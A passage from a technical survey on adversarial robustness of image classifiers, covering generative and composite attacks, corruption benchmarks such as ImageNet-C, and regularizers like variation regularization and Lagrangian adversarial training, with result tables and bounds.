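In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on images made by changing StyleGAN's inputs, and used no pixel attacks. StyleGAN's style inputs control properties like viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise inputs control fine detail. The attack changes these inputs to lower the classifier's loss on the class it considers least likely, and stops when the classifier makes an error. They set no limit on the size of the change, but kept only the adversarial images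 that fooled the classifier within ten steps, and mixed them with an equal number of clean images.

In a check of 4,800 adversarial images, the majority of human labellers chose the intended class 99.2% of the time. On LSUN, a dataset of scenes such as bedrooms, the results were:

| Training | Clean | PGD noise | StAdv warps | Recolouring | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 89.5 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
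| PGD noise | 81.2 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| PAT | 72.4 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

Poursaeed and colleagues report a mean accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for their method and 36.5% for PAT, but the two means cover different attacks. On noise, warps and recolouring, which neither method trained on, their method averages 46.5% and PAT averages 43.0%, and nearly all of the difference comes from recolouring. Their method has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, where it leads PAT by 17 points.

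The 39.4% under PGD is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that latent training alone gives almost no robustness to L∞ noise. Changing StyleGAN's noise inputs may have helped, since Lin and colleagues changed only the style code. Gradient masking or a weaker attack could also explain the difference.

### Mixing two attacks within one budget

Laidlaw and Feizi's combined attacks give each component its full budget. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether combining two attacks still helps when they must share a budget. Their affine attacker chooses β between 0 and 1 and uses a fraction β of the first attack's budget and 1 − β of the second's. With β = 0.5, an attacker allowed either L∞ noise of 4/255 or rotations of 30° could combine noise of 2/255 with a rotation of 15°.

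For a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks is no more effective than using the stronger one alone. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so a mixture changes it by β(w·r₁) + (1 − β)(w·r₂). This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two changes. For example, if a full L∞ perturbation lowers the score by 3 and a full L1 perturbation lowers it by 2, an even mixture lowers it by 2.5.

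Mixing L∞ noise with rotations is different, because the most damaging rotation may not use the whole budget. In Tramèr and Boneh's simple task, a spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Suppose N is 49, the score is 1.1, and either full L∞ noise or the best move lowers the score by 1, so neither attack alone causes an error. If the best move is to the nearest position, it uses only 2/49 of the budget and leaves 47/49 for noise. Together they lower the score by 1.96, which causes an error. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this task the affine attack is strictly stronger against any linear classifier that gives all features positive weights and the strong feature the largest one.

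Against non-linear classifiers, an attacker can gain even by mixing two Lp attacks. The classifier described earlier for this task was right on at least 65% of inputs under either L∞ noise of 0.03 or L1 changes of 3. An affine attacker can use a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two-thirds of the L∞ budget to bring the weak features' mean to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

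Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks on networks with max training:

| Dataset | Attacks | Union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ with L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

The small drop for L∞ with L1 suggests that the CIFAR-10 network is close to linear near the test images. The spatial results may understate the affine attack's strength, because the attacker tried only random rotations and shifts, while the union accuracy comes from a full grid search. Union accuracy can therefore overstate robustness to an attacker who can mix perturbation types.

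### Composite semantic perturbations

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) chained six changes, each with its own full budget. On CIFAR-10 the attacker could shift the hue by any amount, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, change brightness by up to 0.2, rotate by up to 10°, and add L∞ noise of 8/255. The attack uses gradient steps to adjust the single parameter of each semantic change.

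The order matters. Raising a pixel of 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so Hsiung and colleagues search for a good one as follows:

1. Make a table Z with a row for each step and a column for each type of change. The entries are weights, and every row and column sums to 1.
2. Build a blended image. At each step, apply all six changes separately and average the results using that row's weights.
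3. Compute how the classifier's loss on the blended image depends on each weight, and increase the weights that raise it.
4. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until they sum to 1 again.
5. Assign one change to each step according to the weights, and attack the image in that order.

The attack repeats this up to five times. Learned orders raised its success rate compared with random orders, by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

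For training, Hsiung and colleagues started from an L∞-trained network and fine-tuned it on composite attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50 networks, tested with learned orders, were:

| Training | Clean | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
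| Composite, learned order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Composite training triples the L∞-trained network's accuracy under semantic changes, but it trains on the same six changes as the test, so its results provide little evidence about unseen attacks. The results for L∞ training and PAT provide more, since neither used semantic changes in training. Both did much worse than ordinary training. On ImageNet, L∞ training also lowered accuracy under the five semantic changes from 20.6% to 9.0%. L∞ training helped against ReColorAdv, probably because that attack changes colours only slightly, whereas a full hue shift can turn red into green.

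Most of the benefit of composite training comes from searching for damaging changes rather than from choosing their order. When Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to the training images and then ran ordinary adversarial training, their best WideResNet-34 reached 47.5% accuracy under the five semantic changes. Composite training with random orders reached 67.8%. Learning the order as well took nearly twice as long and added at most three points on either test in the table.

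### Diffusion-based attacks

Recent semantic attacks often use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *NatADiff* (2025) steers this process towards images that fool one classifier, then tests them on others. The images don't have to be variations on an existing one. In its tests, adversarial training gave the ResNet and Inception networks no meaningful robustness.

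*AdvAD* (2025) reports an average success rate of 75.3% against adversarially trained models. Its diffusion-guided changes are meant to be imperceptible, so the attack is more a different way of searching for small changes than a semantic attack. *IDATA* (2026) continues the work on unrestricted diffusion attacks that transfer between models.

Success rates for unrestricted attacks mean little unless people still see the intended label, so *SCOOTER* (2025) has people evaluate images from both colour and diffusion attacks. One of the diffusion attacks changes an image's latent code and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the image's structure.

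## From adversarial training to common image corruptions

The attacks discussed so far search for a change that fools a particular network. Cameras, weather and file compression also alter images, but nobody chooses those changes to cause errors. Adversarial training helps with many of these corruptions and hurts with a few. It helps most when the perturbation budget used in training is far too small to stop a serious attack.

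### Measuring robustness to corruptions

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so a single successful perturbation counts as a failure, whereas accuracy on corrupted images is an average over random changes. If 3 out of 1,000 noisy copies of an image fool a network, its average accuracy on those copies is 99.7%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because an attacker could choose one of the three.

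The standard tests come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic warps, pixelation and JPEG compression.

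CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The rules discourage training on any of these corruptions.

The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so every corruption also includes slight compression. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this compression can greatly reduce accuracy. One network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the strongest Gaussian noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published files with the same noise. CIFAR-10-C isn't compressed.

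Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a baseline network. If E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. For ImageNet-C the baseline is AlexNet, and a ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an mCE of 76.7.

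This score can disagree with average accuracy. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used an ordinary network as the baseline for an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10-C. Two of the corruptions are enough to show the effect:

| Corruption | Ordinary network's error | Adversarially trained network's error | Corruption error |
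|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.1 | 13.0 | 255 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.3 | 17.9 | 66 |
| Mean | 16.2 | 15.4 | 160 |

The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall, but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 60% higher than the baseline's. The baseline rarely fails on brightness, so a few extra errors there count heavily. Over all 15 corruptions tested, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but also raised the mCE from 100 to 108. Without brightness and fog, the mCE would have been 84.

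Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so it measures how much accuracy a network loses on corrupted images. A network that gives every image the same label loses none and gets a perfect score of zero.

### From noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same source. Their argument starts with a flat decision boundary at L2 distance d from a correctly classified image. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the value of n. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

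$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If σ = 0.1 and the network errs on 1% of noisy copies, then d = 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, so the 1% error rate implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

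Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

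They also cite a theorem that holds for any decision boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The theorem covers only attacks that start from noisy images, so a network could still be robust around clean images and do badly on noisy ones.

Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, an ordinary MNIST network scored 96.9%, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 78.2%. Its threshold filters block any change of up to 0.3, but this noise pushes about one black pixel in six past that limit.

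Testing on noisy images can also reveal gradient masking, because the test doesn't use an attack and so misleading gradients can't affect it. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied adversarial errors on an artificial image task whose true class boundary they knew. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce removed 90% of these errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also find the images hard to classify.

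### Why fog and contrast get worse

The link to Gaussian noise doesn't extend to every corruption. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C from Yin and colleagues:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
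| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |

Ford and colleagues measured a larger loss on contrast, from 92% to 77%. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 86% to 55%.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns, with gradual changes at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. Noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, and blur mainly removes high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on gradual changes, it should make the network more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and contrast changes.

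To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to images, each with an L2 length of 4. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. They also trained a network without attacks but with a filter that removed fine detail from its input. This network did better on blur and worse on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts.

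*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) used a training penalty to control which frequencies a network responds to. The network biased towards low frequencies was the most robust to blur, while sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies helped with weather and digital corruptions.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, possibly because fog also makes the object behind it fainter, while added noise does not. Cutting contrast to a tenth shrinks an edge of 0.3 to 0.03, about the size of change that a network trained at 8/255 learns to ignore.

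AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image operations during training, avoided most of these losses. It had the best average accuracy, 86%, and an mCE of 64, even without its brightness and contrast operations.

### The best budget for corruptions

Most early tests used networks trained to resist attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, tuned the budget for corruptions instead. On CIFAR-10-C, their ResNet-18 scored 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. (Ford and colleagues had found a gain at 8/255, from 76.3% to 80.9%, but with a larger network and a slightly different set of corruptions.)

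L2 training did a little better, with its best average at a budget of 0.1:

| Corruption | Budget 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

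A budget of 0.1 is small compared with the corruptions' average L2 lengths, which range from 0.4 to 13, but the flat-boundary formula suggests why it is enough for noise. If the boundary is at distance d, random noise about 24d long causes errors 1% of the time. Moving the boundary 0.1 further away therefore lets the model tolerate another 2.4 units of noise at the same error rate, slightly more than the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. An attacker looks for the nearest error, so resisting attacks of length 0.5 requires moving errors at least that far away.

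Larger budgets also reduce clean accuracy, and a network that misclassifies more clean images will usually misclassify more corrupted ones. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.5 barely improves accuracy on Gaussian noise and lowers it by 7 points on brightness and 16 on fog. The formula doesn't explain the gains on blur, which isn't random noise.

Training directly on Gaussian noise has a different problem, which is that it teaches the network little about smaller changes. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.05 almost always has a length close to 2.8. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way had a higher loss on images with less noise than it had trained on. Adding noise to only half of each batch reduced the problem and raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, though Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

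### Perceptual training and augmentation

Kireev and colleagues also simplified perceptual adversarial training (PAT). Instead of searching for an image within an LPIPS budget, their relaxed version changes the network's activations directly, even if no image could produce the result. For one layer, with φ(x) as its activations and h as the rest of the network, the attack solves

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\ L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

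The allowed set is now an ordinary L2 ball, so one gradient step is enough. The full method perturbs the input and five later layers. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for PAT and 1.3 for Lp training.

The table compares these methods with AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image. AugMix also adds a consistency penalty when the model's predictions differ between versions of the same image.

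| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L2, small budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| PAT | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| Relaxed LPIPS | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and relaxed LPIPS | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
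| The same and relaxed LPIPS | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

(The paper's main table gives 80.6% for PAT and 86.6% for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, but its results by severity average 82.4% and 86.9%.)

AugMix beats every form of adversarial training on these benchmarks, and adding relaxed LPIPS training improves it. Some of AugMix's advantage may come from operations that resemble the test corruptions. Adversarial training alone raises accuracy by nine points on CIFAR-10-C but only about one on ImageNet-100-C. Kireev and colleagues chose perturbation budgets using the test corruptions, but choosing them on four other corruptions gave the same test accuracies.

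PAT looks much better in its developers' own tests, which used relative mCE (lower is better):

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| L∞ | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| L2 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The two sets of results are compatible. In Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, corruption lowered PAT's accuracy by 26 points and the ordinary network's by 39. PAT lost less because it started 15 points lower, and it was still less accurate on corrupted images overall. It beat the ordinary network only at the two highest severities, by 36.6% to 35.2% and 29.1% to 25.4%. That PAT network was also trained with a perturbation budget meant for attacks. Even on the relative measure, both versions of PAT did worse than ordinary training on ImageNet-100's weather corruptions.

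### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer adversarial defences don't necessarily do much better than standard adversarial training on corrupted images. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports the best CIFAR-10-C accuracy among the adversarially trained networks it compares, but standard adversarial training came second, 0.57 points behind.

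The benefit of adversarial pretraining depends on how much fine-tuning follows. In the overall rankings of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted five epochs or changed only the last layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth out of 80 combinations of network and training loss.

The separate rankings on clean images, Lp attacks and common corruptions were also similar, with an average correlation of about 0.8. This is probably partly because a better classifier tends to do better on every test.

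High accuracy on corruptions is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a medical image model kept 92% of its clean performance under common corruptions but only 18% under PGD attacks. Another model kept 96% and 30%, but its clean performance was lower on most datasets.

Training choices unrelated to attacks also affect robustness to corruptions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, by training on clean images. A small vision transformer trained with Muon had the highest average accuracy on ImageNet-C and did best on every family of corruptions.

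## Regularizers that reduce the drop on unseen attacks

Most of the defences so far change the images that a network trains on. Another option is to keep the training attack and add a regularizer, a penalty in the loss that favours some networks over others. The usual aim is a network whose outputs change little between altered versions of the same image, in the hope that they will also change little under attacks left out of training. (Trainers can also apply such a penalty later, while fine-tuning a network against a new attack.)

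### The two parts of the gap

Dai and colleagues compare the loss a trainer can measure with the loss that matters. The trainer can measure L̂_S(f), the average worst-case loss of a network f on the training images under the source threat model S. What matters is L_T(f), the expected worst-case loss on new images under the target T, which contains S. The difference splits into two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\underbrace{L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)}_{\text{sample part}}+\underbrace{L_T(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{threat-model part}}$$

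Suppose the loss is 0.3 on attacked training images, 0.9 on new images under the same attack, and 2.4 on new images under the target threat model. Of the total gap of 2.1, 0.6 comes from the new images and 1.5 from the stronger attacker. Earlier work had bounded the gap from new images, but Dai and colleagues knew of no bound on the gap from the change in threat model.

### The variation bound

To bound it, they divide the network into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that turns features into scores. The variation of h over a threat model N is the expected largest distance between the features of two allowed versions of an image:

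$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Their theorem is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where ρ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the scores, and σ is the most the scores can change per unit change in the features. The proof is short:

1. For each image, take the point x₁ in T and the point x₂ in S with the highest loss. The threat-model part is the average difference between these two losses.
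2. The losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between the scores.
3. The scores differ by at most σ times the distance between the features.
4. S lies inside T, so both points are in T, and their features are no further apart than the largest distance in T.

For example, suppose an input has two numbers, and h doubles the first and leaves the second alone. The source is an L2 ball of radius 0.5, which is a circle, and the target is the L∞ ball of the same radius, which is the square around it. In the source, the features are furthest apart for changes of (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which h maps to points 2 apart. In the target, they are furthest apart for opposite corners, which h maps to points such as (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), 2.24 apart. If h's outputs are already the scores, σ is 1. For cross-entropy, ρ is √2, so the worst-case loss can rise by at most 3.16.

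The bound isn't tight, since it is positive even when T equals S and the true difference is zero. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which uses the distance from each point in T to the point in S with the most similar features.

### From source variation to target variation

The trainer doesn't know T, so nobody can minimize V(h, T) directly. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which converts variation on the source into a limit on variation on the target:

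$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

This must hold for every feature extractor the network could learn. The function must also increase with its input and equal zero at zero. If such a function exists, lowering variation on the source lowers the limit on variation for the target, even though s and T are unknown during training.

For linear feature maps, s provably exists and is a straight line, provided the map's largest stretch is at most B times its smallest. With an L2 source of radius ε₂ and a larger L∞ target of radius ε∞ in n dimensions, the proven slope is B√n ε∞/ε₂. In the example, B is 2, so the slope is 2.83, the limit on target variation is 5.66, and the loss bound grows from 3.16 to 8.0. The factor B is unnecessary for an L2 source because variation on an L2 ball already depends on the largest stretch. Without B, the loss bound in the example is 4.0. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets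 of 0.5 and 8/255, the slope without B is about 3.5.

### Adversarial training with variation regularization

The resulting method, AT-VR, adds source variation to the usual training loss with a weight λ:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

A separate PGD search estimates the second maximum. It starts from two random points in the ball and, without using the label, moves both for ten steps to increase the distance between their features. In the main experiments h is the whole network, so the penalty applies to the logits. TRADES and logit pairing are similar but compare an attacked image with the original, while AT-VR compares any two points in the source threat model.

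The table gives accuracies with and without the penalty. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In every column to the right of "Source", the attacker may also use the source attack, and the union also includes recolouring.

| Data and training | λ | Clean | Source | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
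| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 0 | 60.9 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 0.75 | 51.5 | 38.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 0.1 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 42.4 | 31.8 |

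Accuracy on the source attack barely changes, and nearly every other robust accuracy rises. But clean accuracy falls by 3 to 10 points here and by 13 for a larger CIFAR-10 network. Milder penalties reduce it less. With λ = 0.3, the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 79.4% clean accuracy and reached a union accuracy of 8.3%. Max training on all the target attacks gave the same architecture a much higher union accuracy of 27.2%, with 77.8% clean accuracy, but it requires knowing the attacks in advance.

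These comparisons hold the source budget fixed. Training with a larger source budget also trades clean accuracy for robustness, so part of the gain might be available without the regularizer. Dai and colleagues chose which epoch to report by robust accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates all the results.

They used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 columns. Its four attacks gave similar accuracies, and the gradient-free one found no adversarial examples that the others had missed, which is evidence against gradient masking. The largest gain, on StAdv, was measured with a single gradient-based attack. The penalty also raised the L2-trained network's accuracy under elastic warps, a different warping attack, from 13.5% to 25.7%, which supports the StAdv result.

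AT-VR can take three times as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. For L2, a version with one PGD step for each maximum takes less compute and still reached a union accuracy of 10.1%. For L∞, one step works badly because one-step adversarial training is unreliable.

### Perceptual training with the same penalty

Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, with AlexNet measuring the LPIPS distance. These are the CIFAR-10 results for PAT-VR:

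| LPIPS budget | λ | Clean | Union | LPA | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 64.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 |

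At the larger budget, the penalty triples accuracy under LPA but adds only one point of union accuracy. It matters more at the smaller budget, where PAT-VR comes within three points of plain PAT's union accuracy at the larger budget and exceeds its clean accuracy by 13.5 points.

Nearly all of that gain appears between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and L∞ and L2 accuracy fall as StAdv accuracy jumps. Dai and colleagues didn't repeat these runs, so it is hard to know how reliably the jump occurs.

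### Where the argument is weak

Dai and colleagues tested how well the bound predicts losses on CIFAR-10. They measured source and target variation on 315 saved ResNet-18 networks and used the lowest straight line above all the points as the expansion function. They then compared the predicted target loss with the measured one.

| Source | Target | Predicted, no penalty | Measured, no penalty | Predicted, with penalty | Measured, with penalty |
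|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| L∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so a guarantee that the loss is below 3.64 is weak. In the last row, both measured losses exceed the predictions, so the predictions are not valid upper bounds. Working backwards from the figures gives a fitted slope of only about 1.1, whereas doubling the budget doubles the variation of any linear map. The gradient search may have underestimated variation on the larger ball.

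For the L∞-trained network, the penalty reduced the gap between the loss under StAdv and the source loss from 4.20 to 0.85. Part of that reduction came from the source loss rising from 0.93 to 1.26.

The more basic difficulty is that an expansion function need not exist. Take images with only black (0) and white (1) pixels, and an L∞ source budget of 0.3. From a pixel's value x, two ReLU units can compute

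$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.3))-\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.7))$$

The result is 0 for every value up to 0.3 and 0.4α for every value from 0.7 up, so the feature's variation on the source is zero. An attacker who can turn a black pixel white changes the feature by 0.4α, and α can be any size. Since s must be zero at zero, no expansion function covers this feature. The threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in MNIST networks work in much the same way, and a penalty on source variation does not discourage features that have no variation on the source.

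Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general. Across their 315 networks, variation on one threat model tended to rise with variation on another, but they tested only one architecture and a few attacks.

### A perturbation size for each image

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, change the training attack instead of the training loss. PGD pushes most images to the edge of the ball, whatever the image. Their attack has no ball, only a charge for distance:

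$$\max_\delta\ L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The attack takes five gradient steps, during which the penalty weight rises from 0.1λ to 0.63λ and the step size shrinks to 16% of its starting value. It made larger changes to CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified confidently and correctly, and almost none to those the network confidently misclassified.

The argument that this helps against unseen attacks rests on how slowly the loss rises with the budget. By the envelope theorem, the worst-case loss at the chosen size rises at a rate of λ per unit of L2 budget, so with λ = 0.4, a perturbation 0.1 longer can add only about 0.04 to the loss. Azizmalayeri and Rohban measured an average rate of 0.38 for their network after training, compared with 0.86 for L2 training and 0.76 for PAT.

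The argument works only for attacks with nearly the same L2 length as those in training. Shifting the sharp black-and-white edge from the earlier example by 0.3 pixels produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 2.9, which is too large for this kind of approximation to hold. Their StAdv results must therefore have another explanation.

To make the CIFAR-10 comparison fair, they tuned each method's budget to give similar clean accuracies. The last column averages seven unseen perturbations: the three shown to its left, elastic warps, a few-pixel attack, random noise, and blur.

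| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | Recolouring | JPEG | Unseen mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 80.0 | 53.4 | 38.5 | 16.2 | 58.9 | 38.6 | 40.8 |
| L2 | 78.6 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 19.7 | 53.6 | 60.1 | 47.7 |
| PAT | 80.3 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Lagrangian | 80.4 | 48.1 | 54.2 | 41.6 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 55.4 |

The lead over PAT is 5.9 points, or 4.2 if noise and blur are excluded because they aren't attacks. On ImageNet-100, the lead is 3.2 points. PAT's training attack also penalizes distance, so the comparison suggests that penalizing plain L2 distance works at least as well as penalizing LPIPS distance. Varying the perturbation size by image explains some of the gain over ordinary training. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban used smaller budgets in L∞ training for images the network was less sure of, mean accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 40.8% to 44.5%.

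Training takes about half as long as with ten-step PGD. But the network was only 1.5% accurate under LPA, and the main L∞ and L2 results were measured with 40-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. Just using the gradient instead of its sign in PGD cut the L2-trained network's accuracy at 16/255 from 18.0% to 10.6%, so stronger attacks might change the figures.

### Manifold regularization

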